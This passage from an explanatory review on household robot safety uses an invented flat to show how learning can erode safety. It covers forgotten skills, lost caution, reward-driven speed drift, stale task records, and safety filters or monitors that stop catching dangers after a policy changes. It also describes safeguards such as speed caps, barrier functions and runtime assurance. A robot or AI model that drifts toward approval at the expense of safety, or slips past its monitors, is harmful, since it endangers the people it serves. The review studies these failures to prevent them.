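Starting from the person also reveals hazards that involve no contact. Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, consider Care-O-bot, a mobile assistant that can remind people to take medicine or warn them that the oven is on. They treat these prompts as safety functions, so a missing, wrong or too frequent prompt is a hazard, just as a failed brake is. Designers of assistive robots often want users to keep doing things for themselves, so the robot may provide only part of the protection against a fire, and the user still has to turn the oven off.

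Suppose the woman in the example takes her tablets only when the robot prompts her, twice a day. The chance that she takes a given dose is then

P(taken) = P(prompt given) × P(noticed) × P(acted on),

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. With illustrative values of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.98, she misses about two of the 60 doses in a month. If her hearing gets worse and she notices only 90% of the prompts, she misses about seven. The robot's log would look equally good in both months, because it would still give 99.9% of its prompts.

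Menon and Holthaus argue that repeating a prompt more loudly may make things worse. People find reminders irritating when they come too often, at a bad moment or in a mechanical voice, and irritated users may ignore the robot or switch it off, and so miss the alerts that matter most. The paper suggests that when a user is close to this point, the robot should postpone routine interruptions, such as offering a drink, or show them silently on a screen, and use an urgent voice only for danger.

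This is a position paper, and much of its support comes from other settings, such as a study in which drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it was useful. Menon and Holthaus do not measure how much irritation makes an older person stop listening, but they planned a user study to find out. Their argument is still reason enough to add missed prompts to the hazard list. They also mention that inexperienced users may give the robot instructions that interfere with its safety functions. If the family tells the robot to stay in the kitchen during visits, for example, it cannot see whether the woman has taken her evening tablets.

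### Physical and semantic hazards

The three starting points help an analyst decide where to look for hazards. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) classify the hazards in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*. They call hazards "contextual" when safety depends on the wider situation as well as the robot's own physical state. Contextual hazards may be physical or semantic. They treat robots that act against people's values and people who misuse robots as separate problems.

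A robot is physically safe as long as the state x of the robot and its surroundings, including positions, speeds and forces, stays outside the set U of unsafe states. Collisions, falls, dropped objects and excessive force can all be described as states in U, and engineers have been developing methods to prevent them for decades.

Semantic safety depends on what things are and what they mean to people. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A robot might do any of these while performing each movement perfectly. In the example flat, it might put the tablets on the same spot on the side table every evening. That is safe on Tuesday, when the woman is alone, but dangerous on Saturday, when a four-year-old is in the room. To recognise the danger, the robot needs to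 know that the tablets are medicine and that small children put things in their mouths.

The paper places the two kinds of hazard on a spectrum, according to how much the judgment depends on context and how long the harm takes to appear. Spilled tea scalds at once, whereas a blanket may lie on a heater for hours before the heating comes on. The two measures do not always rise together. The danger of the blueberry depends heavily on the child's age, yet the child could choke within seconds. An analyst should therefore record the delay separately, because it determines how much time there is to correct a mistake.

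### The lamp, the cord and the pitcher

Connections between objects can also create hazards. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot asked to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot recognises both objects and plans a path on which its arm touches only the lamp. When it lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table.

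The robot may have missed that the cord links the lamp to the pitcher. Or it may have noticed the link but failed to predict the pull, or predicted the pull but failed to limit its movement. These failures need different fixes, since a better view of the cord will not help a robot that cannot predict what the cord will do. If the robot cannot see where the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues would have it look from another angle or ask the user before moving anything. They also propose a test that changes only the route of the cord and keeps the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same. The tester checks whether the robot restricts its movement when the cord is caught, and whether the pitcher moves.

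The lamp case is a thought experiment, but the paper also reports a related result from CORE, a system that works out safety rules for a robot from its camera images. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing a boundary in the wrong place. CORE had no trouble enforcing correct boundaries, so better collision avoidance would not have prevented those failures.

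An analyst could find the lamp hazard in more than one way. By applying the HAZOP guide word "as well as" to "the lamp moves", they could consider whether something else moves too. A survey of the room might also reveal the cord, although the analyst would still have to notice where it runs. The flat in the example could have a similar hazard if the new rug extended from the hall under the side table. A wheel that pushed up the rug might then tip the table and the hot tea on it, even though the robot had kept well clear of both.

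Tsai and colleagues also sort the changes a household robot should handle according to their source. Their example is a robot that must carry a hot drink without spilling it on anyone. The last column applies their categories to the invented flat.

| Source of change | Example from Tsai and colleagues | Safe response | In the example flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating environment | A chair moves into the path | Go round it or stop | The daughter lays a rug |
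| System state and history | A new task arrives while the robot holds the drink | Secure the drink first | The woman asks for her tablets while the robot is carrying tea |
| Commanded input | Someone asks for an unsafe speed | Limit the speed or refuse | The grandchild tells the robot to race |
| Component fault or compromise | The robot misses a person, or its plan has been altered | Block the unsafe movement | A smear on the camera hides the child |
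| Physical uncertainty or disturbance | The floor is more slippery than expected | Compensate or stop | A visitor brings in rain on wet shoes |

The table is a useful prompt for a survey, and Tsai and colleagues do not claim that handling all five rows would make a robot safe in every home. The table has no row for a user whose abilities change. An analyst could put the woman's slower walking under the operating environment, but that would treat her much like the chair. Stopping safely with a full mug falls under the limits on the robot's movement.

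### A hazard table for the household

Analysts usually record each hazard in a table with its severity and likelihood. Woodman and colleagues combine these into four risk classes, using a matrix from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Class I is intolerable, and class II is undesirable and acceptable only if reducing the risk is impracticable or grossly expensive. Class III is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth, and class IV is negligible. In their method, any hazard in class I or II needs a safety requirement that brings it down to class III or IV.

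The severities and likelihoods in the next table are illustrative. "Probable" means about once in 10 years of use in one home, "occasional" once in 100, "remote" once in 1,000, "improbable" once in 10,000, and "incredible" even less often. "Catastrophic" means a death, "critical" a lasting injury, and "marginal" an injury or illness that heals with treatment. The robot's software and speed stay as they were in January.

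| Change | Situation and harm | Severity | Likelihood before and after | Class before and after | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking frame, April | The robot meets the woman in the hall; she steps back and falls | Critical | Improbable, then remote | III, then III | She takes longer to reach the kitchen; a new object moves with her |
| Rug, June | The edge of the rug jolts the mug; she slips on spilled tea | Critical | Remote, then occasional | III, then II | The daughter reports it; the wheels turn further than the robot moves |
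| Grandchild, September | The child runs into the robot and hot tea spills on him | Critical | Incredible, then occasional | IV, then II | The family announces a visit; the cameras detect a much shorter person |
| Grandchild, September | The child swallows tablets that the robot left on the side table | Catastrophic | Incredible, then remote | IV, then II | A child is in the room while tablets are within reach |
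| Grandchild, September | Noisy visits drown out the prompts; missed doses make the woman ill | Marginal | Occasional, then probable | III, then II | Tablets are left in the weekly box |

The matrix's classes are so broad that the hazard in the first row stays in class III even though the woman's risk of a serious fall has increased tenfold. An analyst who compared only the classes would conclude that the frame made no difference, so the table should keep the likelihoods as well.

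The last column matters because a family should not have to wait for an injury to learn that something has changed. A harm that occurs once in 100 years in a given home has about a 99% chance of not occurring in the first year, so a year without accidents is little evidence that the new rug is safe. At the same rate, a manufacturer with 10,000 such robots in use would see about 100 injuries a year. Even a "remote" harm, such as the fatal poisoning in the fourth row, would happen about ten times a year across those robots, which may be a reason to require a far lower likelihood than the one in the matrix.

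Each row also covers only one change, whereas real changes can happen together. Ten changes can occur in 1,023 combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), and Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that this kind of growth may make their method impractical. A sensible shortcut is to start with changes that can affect the same place at the same time. In this flat, the rug, the frame and the child can all be in the hall at teatime. If the woman parks her frame there to make room for the child to play, the robot may have to turn sharply on the rug with a full mug, and she will have nothing to hold on to if she has to step out of its way.

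## How learning can make a safe robot unsafe

Suppose that in the example household only the robot changes after January. It keeps learning from the woman's reactions, her daughter's lessons and its own records of past tasks. That learning alone can make it more dangerous. Researchers have measured some failures caused by such learning on physical robots and others only in simulation. They have argued that the rest could happen, based on how such robots work.

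### Losing one skill while learning another

A vision-language-action model stores all its skills in one shared set of numbers, its weights. To teach it a new chore, engineers usually fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on recordings of that chore. The training program repeatedly compares the model's proposed movements with the recorded ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If the recordings show only the new chore, the program does not penalise adjustments that make the model worse at old chores. Researchers call the resulting loss of skill catastrophic forgetting.

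In the flat, the daughter might spend a weekend teaching the robot to fold towels. On Monday it folds them neatly but holds the mug too loosely, because it learned to use a soft grip on the towels. An old chore that gets worse soon after a new lesson is a sign of this problem, though a family could easily mistake it for a worn gripper.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on physical robot arms. They taught a pretrained model, π0.5, five one-armed tasks in sequence, using 500 demonstrations of each. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion. Models trained on a single task each averaged 86.9, but the model that learned all five in turn averaged only 31.4 at the end. The team measured the loss on earlier tasks as

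backward transfer = average of (final score − score just after learning the task),

leaving out the last task. The result was −81. The four earlier tasks had averaged about 99 points when the model had just learned them, and they averaged 18 at the end. One had fallen to zero.

The team then tried experience replay, which mixes some recordings of old tasks into the training for each new one. With replay, the final average rose to 97.2. Keeping 2% of the old recordings prevented nearly all the forgetting if the training program used them often enough. When it used them in only 5% of training batches, backward transfer fell to −21.

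Other experiments have found less forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared large pretrained models with smaller ones trained from scratch, on simulated tasks for a robot arm. With replay of 2% of the old data, the pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points on earlier tasks, and the smaller ones lost 40 to 50. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, needed no old data at all. Their simulated robots learned from their own attempts, with a reward for success, instead of copying demonstrations. The team also froze the original weights W₀ and trained only a small addition to them, so that the new weights were

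W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀. Success on earlier tasks hardly changed. Forgetting increased markedly when the team removed any one of the three ingredients: the large pretrained model, the small addition or the learning from the robot's own attempts.

The table gives the change on earlier tasks in points out of 100. Negative numbers mean forgetting.

| Experiment | Robots | Training on new tasks only | With replay of old tasks |
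|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, copying demonstrations | Physical arms | −81 with one arm, −69 with two | +1.5 and +1.9 |
| *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, copying demonstrations | Simulated arm | −70 and −75 for two pretrained models | About 0 for both |
| Hu and colleagues, learning from the robot's own attempts | Simulated arm | −0.3, −1.0 and +2.4 on three sets of tasks | −0.6, −4.5 and +0.2 |

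The first two rows agree more than their titles suggest, since even the "surprisingly resistant" models forgot most of what they had learned when training did not replay old data. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar loss in another simulation, where success on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%. Zhu and colleagues also give reasons to trust simulated results less. The tasks resemble one another, the models may have been pretrained on them, and some experimenters calculated settings from the whole series of tasks in advance, which gave the model information about later tasks. The result in the third row is encouraging, but it comes from simulated robots and depends on conditions that a household robot learning by copying its owner does not meet.

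A home robot may also have no old recordings to replay, because earlier demonstrations may no longer be accessible once a robot is in use (*When Robots Sleep*, 2026). The paper also describes skill-coupling collapse, a loss that separate tests of each skill can miss. Each skill still works to some extent alone, but the skills no longer work reliably together in one policy. The example robot might still hold a mug level while standing and steer round a chair with empty hands, yet tip the mug when carrying it round a chair.

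Lost skills can return quickly. In the simulated study of pretrained models, a few steps of retraining restored much of the old performance, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the network. That makes a repair easier, but someone has to notice the loss first. Another option is to add skills without changing the weights. The system in *HOST* (2026) learns a new skill this way from one video, and it kept its success rate on seven earlier tasks, while three fine-tuned models in the same comparison kept 20%, 22% and 43% of theirs.

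### Losing caution while keeping the skill

All these experiments scored how well the robot completed its tasks. A robot could keep a perfect score for delivering tea and still stop slowing down as it approaches the armchair. The change would show up only if someone repeated an earlier measurement, such as the robot's speed over the last metre.

Replay protects such habits poorly because the situations that call for them are rare. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026), which tested its own method only in simulation, warns that a small replay store may miss rare or safety-critical situations. Suppose that the robot had to stop suddenly for someone on one in every 500 recorded trips, and that it keeps ten trips chosen at random. The chance that the store contains even one sudden stop is

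1 − (499/500)¹⁰ ≈ 2%.

Replaying those ten trips would probably preserve the tea round without preserving the emergency stop.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule against this, which they call monotonicity. It forbids any change that reduces the robot's performance on a protected list of safety-critical measures. They would still allow some forgetting, because a robot with a new gripper should discard what it knew about the old one. To their knowledge, no existing humanoid system explicitly enforces such a rule. The surveyed systems therefore have no explicit barrier against losing safety skills through learning, although a separate fixed controller might still prevent harm. This finding does not mean that today's humanoids have lost those skills.

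Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, express the two requirements mathematically. For every earlier task k, the current policy π should satisfy

reward_k(π) ≥ best reward_k − ε and cost_k(π) ≤ d_k.

The first condition allows the robot to lose at most ε of its earlier performance. The second keeps a measure of unsafe behavior, such as the expected number of tipped mugs, below a limit d_k. In one of the researchers' simulations, a robot arm does everyday tasks beside a coffee mug and receives a penalty for tipping it. The task changes every two million steps, and the whole sequence then repeats to test what the arm has retained. In two others, a running robot must stay below a speed limit while it loses and regains its legs. Across the three simulations, existing methods generally failed to prevent both forgetting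 and safety violations, and the researchers' own methods helped only partly.

Homes are harder than these simulations partly because the simulated robots were told when a task had changed, and a home robot may not be. The simulations' limits were also averages. Meeting an average limit would not be enough for a robot carrying hot tea, because it could still scald someone once in a thousand trips.

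Fine-tuning can also damage a model's knowledge of what things mean, which semantic safety depends on. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from. OpenVLA did worse in nearly every category of visual knowledge, and worst on traffic signs, arrows, public-information symbols and weather. Only its knowledge of colours survived, probably because robot recordings contain plenty of coloured objects and few signs. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute such losses to the mismatch between the internet data these models first train on and the robot data that follows. Engineers can freeze the vision-language part, but *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) notes that this limits how well the model can adapt to robot control.

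If the ability to recognise warning labels declines in the same way, the example robot might still fetch "the blue bottle" but no longer recognise the corrosive symbol on it. A family would not notice the change until the robot needed to recognise that symbol. A tester could find the loss by showing the robot the same set of labels before and after each round of training.

### More skill without more caution

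A clumsy robot may seem cautious only because it fails at dangerous tasks as well as harmless ones. As practice makes it more capable, it may start to succeed at both.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested whether robots fail at hazardous tasks because they are cautious or because they lack skill. They built pairs of simulated scenes, one safe and one hazardous, that require almost the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a hob. They fine-tuned four models on safe demonstrations only, with no hazardous instructions, and tested each model on ten such pairs early and late in training. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones.

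The team also recorded how far each attempt went. An attempt began when the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, and it reached a later "commit" stage when the hazard was almost irreversible. Without these stages, a robot that dropped the power bank just above the hob would have looked as safe as one that refused to move. The researchers repeated the test on a physical Franka arm with one of the models and five pairs of tasks, and found the same pattern.

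This differs from forgetting because the models may never have been able to turn knowledge about hobs into a refusal, and early in training their lack of skill hid the problem. In January, the robot in the flat might fumble most attempts to set down a plastic tray. By June, after months of practice at the dining table, it could place the tray accurately on a hot ring if someone carelessly asked it to. A warning sign would be that the robot completes more tasks but doesn't refuse or question dangerous requests more often.

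### A preference that conflicts with safety

The robot's faster tea rounds need no forgetting and no mistake about what the woman wants. It tries a slightly quicker trip, she thanks it, and it keeps the new speed. A few weeks later it tries a quicker one still. A learning program that took account of both her approval and the danger would choose the speed v that gives the highest value of

R(v) − p(v) × H,

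where R(v) is her average approval, p(v) is the probability of a spill that hurts someone, and H is how bad that would be on the same scale. A program that learns only from approval leaves out the second term. A program that estimates p(v) from the robot's own trips has a similar problem, because the estimate remains zero until the first accident.

Suppose that at the faster speed the robot spills tea on someone once in 500 trips. The chance of no such spill in 90 afternoons is 0.998⁹⁰, or about 84%. After three months, the robot would probably have been thanked often and shown no sign of danger. A more accurate model of her wishes would not help, because she really does want her tea sooner. The records would show the robot's speed gradually increasing as she becomes more satisfied, but a family looking for complaints or error messages would find none.

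*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, where users choose a setting themselves, from personalisation, where the robot builds a model of a particular person and adjusts to it. If the woman had chosen "fast" from a menu, she would know that the robot had become faster and how to reverse the change, but she may know neither when the robot infers her preference from thanks.

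The review also gives reasons to want personalisation. In one experiment it describes, people learned more from a personalised tutor when it was a robot in the room than when it was a voice or an on-screen character. Andriella and colleagues suggest that physical presence makes personalised behaviour more persuasive, and so may increase both its benefits and its harms. Drawing on workshops and published studies, they list loss of autonomy, manipulation and biased models of the user among the main risks.

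The conflict over the tea speed is inferred from how such learning works, not observed in an experiment. In the closest tests above, Coursey and colleagues rewarded simulated runners for moving forward and penalized them for exceeding a speed limit. The penalty signaled to the learning programs when the runners were too fast, but the woman's thanks give the robot no such signal.

### The wrong teacher and the poor lesson

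A robot can also learn a preference accurately and apply it to the wrong person. For example, a daughter who visits her mother every Sunday might like the robot to hold out her mug of tea before the robot has fully stopped. She is usually standing in the hall when the tea arrives, and she praises the robot for doing this. If the robot stores the preference under "tea" without recording whose it is, it will do the same on Monday for her mother, who is sitting down and cannot easily lean away from a moving mug.

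The person who gives the most feedback may not be the one most affected by what the robot learns. For example, the daughter might drink one cup in seven but make most of the comments. Andriella and colleagues add that people's feedback can be contradictory and can change over time, so even a correctly labelled preference may no longer apply. The error shows up as a change in the robot's behaviour after a particular person visits, or as a habit that suits someone other than the person in front of it. Either is easier to trace if the robot records who gave each piece of feedback. This risk, too, is argued for rather than measured.

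A robot can also learn unsafe movements from poor demonstrations. A robot that learns by imitation tries to match its teacher's movements, and its training score measures how closely it does so. If the daughter demonstrates the tea round with an empty mug and swings the arm over her mother's lap, a robot with a perfect score has learned to swing a mug over someone's lap. Nothing in the recording indicates that the shortcut was acceptable only because the mug was empty. The sign of this problem is that the robot repeats an odd detail of the lesson where it makes no sense.

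Even good demonstrations can do harm if they are too narrow. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* describes an experiment on a physical two-armed ALOHA robot, in which a model was fine-tuned on 30 expert demonstrations of a single task, "Pick up the green cube". Afterwards the model followed instructions less well and relied more on visual input. A home robot with the same fault might fetch the mug it was trained on even when the user asked for something else. It might do the same when told to "stop", if the policy itself had to interpret the word. A tester can check for this fault by keeping the scene the same and changing only the request.

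*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, August 2026) describes the design of a study that may show how well ordinary carers teach robots, but has no results yet. The researchers plan to recruit people who care for older adults, from nurses to neighbours, with no background in robotics or computer science. Participants will teach a pair of robot arms by moving them by hand in the Aware Home, a house at Georgia Tech. One group will visit three times. On the first visit they will practise dividing a task into skills and watch an expert's videos, on the second they will teach new tasks with automated feedback, and on the third they will teach tasks of their own choosing. A comparison group will skip the first visit.

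Its three research questions concern task performance, user experience and whether people can predict how well the robot will do. The last is the most relevant to safety. The researchers will calculate it as

|actual performance − expected performance|.

The absolute value is the same whether a carer expects 90% and gets 60% or expects 60% and gets 90%, but only the carer who expects too much is likely to leave the robot alone with a hot drink. For a safety analysis, the team would need to report the direction of the error as well as its size.

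### A record that is no longer true

Robots that remember earlier tasks can act on records that no longer match the world. Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that wipes up washable paint with a cloth. Someone interrupts the robot while it is rinsing the cloth, and later someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is dark and folded, so the robot cannot see whether paint remains, and its task record may list the cloth as "cleaned" although the robot never finished rinsing it.

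The mistake begins when the robot records a step in its plan as if it were a fact about the cloth. Because of the interruption, the record does not match the cloth's actual state, and the change of task removes the context that might have prompted the robot to check. When the robot later looks up the cloth, it finds nothing to mark the record as uncertain. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a robot washing a cup. Completing the right motions does not show that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs a separate test.

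This mistake is only a nuisance when it leaves paint on a chair, but it can also injure someone. In the flat, the robot might be rinsing bathroom cleaner out of a cloth when the woman calls for her tea. If it leaves the rinsing unfinished but records the cloth as clean, it may use the cloth that evening on the tray she eats from. An investigator should look for records that mark a job as complete but have no observation attached, such as a camera image or a person's confirmation.

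Tsai and colleagues would keep a restriction on the cloth until the robot has a new observation of that cloth, a valid confirmation or a prediction from a trusted physical model. They propose a test with washable paint and white fabric. The final scene is the same in all three versions of the test, but in one the robot has verified the cleaning, in another someone interrupted the cleaning, and in the third the robot has only recorded it as complete. The tester measures how much paint is left on the cloth and how much reaches the fabric. The tester could also add similar cloths or move the original to check whether the robot keeps track of the right one.

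This is a thought experiment with a proposed test, so it has no results. Related systems have gone further. SafeMem, which Tsai and colleagues describe, keeps track of objects after they leave the camera's view and has run on a physical Franka arm. SafeManip includes a rule against touching a clean surface with a contaminated tool, but it relies on the simulator to supply whether the tool is contaminated, which a physical robot would have to determine itself.

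A system's memories can also weaken the effects of its safety training. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which software agents, programs that carry out tasks without a robot body, gradually behaved less safely as they accumulated memories they had written themselves. This is a reason to test household robots for the same effect, but it isn't evidence that the effect occurs in them.

### A safety filter built for an earlier policy

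A safety filter checks each proposed movement and alters or blocks it if it would break a stated limit. The filter may become less reliable when the robot's policy changes, even if nobody changes the filter itself. Engineers may have set its alarm thresholds using recordings of normal trips under the old policy, or assumed that the robot brakes in a certain way. Once the policy learns to move differently, the filter can miss dangerous movements or block harmless ones.

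A robot that learns to move faster can become too fast for its safety monitor. If the monitor checks the path ahead every half second, the robot travels 15 centimetres between checks at 0.3 metres per second and 25 centimetres at 0.5. A monitor that was just quick enough for the January trips could now respond too late, even though every component works as its makers intended. The robot might also learn to carry the mug lower, where its own arm hides the mug from the monitor's camera.

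The clearest sign that learning has affected a robot's safety is a sudden change in how often its safety filter intervenes. More interventions may mean that the new policy is riskier, or that the filter is wrongly flagging safe but unfamiliar movements. Fewer may mean that the robot is safer, or that the filter no longer detects the danger. To tell the difference, a tester can stage a known hazard and check whether the filter still responds in time.

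Nguyen and colleagues argue that any check is only as reliable as the model it uses. For example, if a wrist joint wears but the filter's model still describes a new one, the filter will predict movements that the arm no longer makes. Tsai and colleagues add that a passed check applies only to the robot's representation of the rule and the evidence available at the time. Neither paper tests a filter before and after the policy learns something new.

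*HazardArena* also shows the limits of a monitor. Chen and colleagues added a separate vision-language model that checked the request and the scene at the start of a task and again about every 20 steps, and could make the robot hold still. This monitor missed some hazards. Because the policy was frozen, the misses came from the monitor's own limits and not from a mismatch between the two. If the policy had kept learning, a mismatch could have caused further mistakes. The team also tried adding examples of refusal to the policy's training, but the policy relied on superficial patterns when a safe scene closely resembled a dangerous one.

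### When the user and the robot adjust to each other

Lee's point that a robot and its user change each other's behaviour matters more when the robot learns. If the woman stops watching for the robot, it may treat her lack of reaction as a sign she is comfortable and begin to give way later. She then gets used to that, and her continued calm leads the robot to leave even less room. Each responds sensibly to the other, but together they use up the safety margin both relied on.

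Together, the two changes can leave her too little time to move. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that in January the robot starts to give way one metre from her while travelling at 0.3 metres per second. If it fails to turn, she has about 3.3 seconds to move. By autumn it waits until it is 0.6 metres away and travels at 0.5 metres per second, which leaves her 1.2 seconds. She needs one second to step aside if she is watching and 1.5 seconds if she has to look up first, so by autumn she has enough time only if she is already watching.

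| Robot's behaviour | She is watching | She has stopped watching |
|---|---|---|
| January: 3.3 seconds of warning | 2.3 seconds to spare | 1.8 seconds to spare |
| Autumn: 1.2 seconds of warning | 0.2 seconds to spare | 0.3 seconds too late |

Some evidence supports the human half of this process, in which a person grows less watchful. In one longer study that Andriella and colleagues summarise, people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. In another, people were more willing to keep using a robot than a smart speaker after it had made mistakes. Neither study found that people trusted the robot more than the alternative overall, and trust ratings do not measure whether someone still looks up when a robot approaches. The full loop, in which a robot learns from a person who is growing less watchful, has been argued for but not demonstrated.

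The warning signs would be that the woman and the robot get closer to each other, and that she glances at it, steps aside or asks it to slow down less often. Testing the woman and the robot separately could miss the danger, because a volunteer who had never met the robot would watch it closely and step clear of the autumn version, and the woman would have time to avoid the January version.

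## Limits that hold whatever the robot learns

By autumn, the example robot moves faster and gives way later than it did in January, and nobody chose either change. A manufacturer cannot foresee every such habit, but it can decide in advance what the robot will not do, whatever movement the learned policy proposes. The simplest limits are mechanical and need no information about the home. More ambitious limits rely on the robot's information about where the woman is, what it is carrying or what a hob is for, and any of this can be wrong.

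### Light bodies and fixed caps

A moving robot of mass m and speed v carries energy

E = ½mv².

A 30-kilogram robot, the weight of NEO, has 9.6 joules of kinetic energy at 0.8 metres per second. If its hard shell hits someone and the robot stops within one centimetre, the average force is 960 newtons. Padding that compresses by four centimetres reduces the force to 240 newtons. These figures are illustrative and ignore any movement by the person, but they show why makers of home robots favour light arms, soft covers and springs in the joints. Retraining cannot change a robot's mass or remove its padding, but it can change how fast the robot moves, and going from 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second nearly triples the energy. Padding also does not prevent burns from spilled hot tea.

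A speed cap is almost as simple. The motor controller receives the speed that the policy proposes and sends on

v = min(v_proposed, v_max).

A force cap limits the motors' effort in the same way. Both caps hold however much the robot learns, provided that the policy cannot change them. A laboratory can check them by commanding the robot to exceed them and measuring the result.

The drawback is that a single speed cap has to suit every task. The example robot's cap of 0.8 metres per second did not prevent the faster tea rounds. A cap of 0.3 metres per second would have prevented them, but it would also have applied when the robot fetched a cardigan. The manufacturer could set a lower cap for carrying open cups, but that cap would depend on the robot's perception to recognise when it was holding one.

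### Slowing down near a boundary

A fixed cap also treats a robot three metres from the woman in the same way as one 30 centimetres from her. A safety filter can take the distance into account. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. Engineers choose h so that it is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For the tea round, h might be the distance to the woman minus half a metre. The filter accepts a movement only if

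dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. In plain words, the robot may use up its safety margin, but it must do so more slowly as the margin shrinks, and it must stop doing so when none is left.

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, used α(h) = 0.25h in their camera-based system, CORE. With h in metres, this lets a robot approach the boundary at 0.5 metres per second when it is two metres away, but at only 0.05 when it is 20 centimetres away. If the policy proposes something faster, the filter picks the permitted command u that minimises

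‖u − u_policy‖²,

which is the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. In an empty hall it changes nothing.

The filter needs the policy's proposed command but not how the policy calculated it, so the proof still applies after retraining. If the robot starts in a safe state and meets the condition at every moment, it stays in safe states. The proof assumes that h describes the real danger, that the model of the robot's motion is accurate and that the robot can carry out the corrected command. CORE's model assumes that the controller can set speed directly, so the robot can always be told to stand still. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that systems such as fast cars need more detailed models. A robot carrying a full cup needs one even at walking pace, because it cannot stop abruptly without spilling.

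### The same gap with an empty and a full cup

Suppose the example robot eventually learns to travel at its cap of 0.8 metres per second. It makes as many trips back to the kitchen with an empty mug as it makes to the armchair with a full one, and over many trips it learns to pass people with a gap of 0.7 metres. One day the woman steps into its path at that distance. With a delay t before the brakes act, the robot needs a stopping distance of

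d = vt + v² / 2a.

All the values in the table are illustrative.

| | Empty cup | Full cup |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest acceptable braking, a | 1 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| Distance covered during a 0.3-second delay | 0.24 m | 0.24 m |
| Braking distance | 0.32 m | 0.80 m |
| Total stopping distance | 0.56 m | 1.04 m |
| Distance to spare from a 0.7-metre gap | 0.14 m | −0.34 m |

The learned habit is therefore safe only with an empty cup, although the robot stays within its speed cap on both trips. With a full cup, it must pass at about 0.63 metres per second or less. A filter can enforce this if engineers define h as the gap minus the stopping distance and give the filter the right value of a for each load. Even then, the calculation assumes the woman stands still. The gentle stop takes 2.3 seconds, and a child running towards the robot could cover several metres in that time.

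A robot that brakes smoothly can still spill the liquid it is carrying if its controller does not account for the liquid. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) had a physical Franka arm carry a cylindrical container with an inner diameter of eight centimetres, holding water ten centimetres deep. They triggered an emergency stop at about the fastest point of the movement, roughly half a metre per second. A controller that braked smoothly but ignored the liquid stopped the arm in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water surface by 22.3 degrees and spilling the water.

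Their own controller treats the water as a pendulum hanging inside the container and repeatedly calculates the fastest stop that keeps the tilt below a set limit, here five degrees. The stop took 0.87 seconds, and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The extra 0.14 seconds prevented the spill. Both controllers had the same penalty for jerky movement, so smooth braking alone would not have prevented it.

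The result depended on a reasonable model of the liquid. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately made the model's pendulum 50% too long, the water tilted by 8.1 degrees, compared with the 5.5 degrees their simulation had predicted. When they made it 50% too short, the stop took 0.99 seconds and the water tilted by 1.8 degrees. A manufacturer that does not know which mug a customer will use might therefore prefer a pendulum that is too short to one that is too long, but the simulation did not reproduce the benefit, so it would need to be tested on each robot.

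The method also assumes that the container has a simple shape, that the liquid's surface is level when the stop begins and that the robot can move freely in any direction. Mugs often have awkward shapes, and a narrow hall restricts the robot's movements. Learning is most likely to break the assumption of a level surface, because Hynninen and Kyrki rely on a separate motion planner to carry the liquid without sloshing. If a learned policy starts to carry the mug jerkily, the tea may already be swaying when the stop begins, and the calculation will then start from the wrong state.

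### A backup that can still work

A robot can hand control to a simpler backup program, which engineers have written and tested separately, instead of correcting each movement. This approach is called runtime assurance. Before each step, a monitor predicts where the policy's proposed movement would leave the robot. The movement goes ahead only if the backup could bring the robot to a safe state from there. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once, while it can still succeed. A related method, the predictive safety filter, keeps a complete backup path ready at all times.

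On the tea round, simply stopping is a poor backup. Tsai and colleagues point out that abrupt braking may spill a hot drink, dropping an object may hurt someone, and freezing may make a robot unstable. Even after a clean stop, the robot would be standing in the hall with a full mug, blocking a woman with a walking frame. A better backup would have the robot slow down gently, keep the mug upright, move aside and set the mug down on a clear surface. It would also have to work without the policy, in case the policy had caused the problem.

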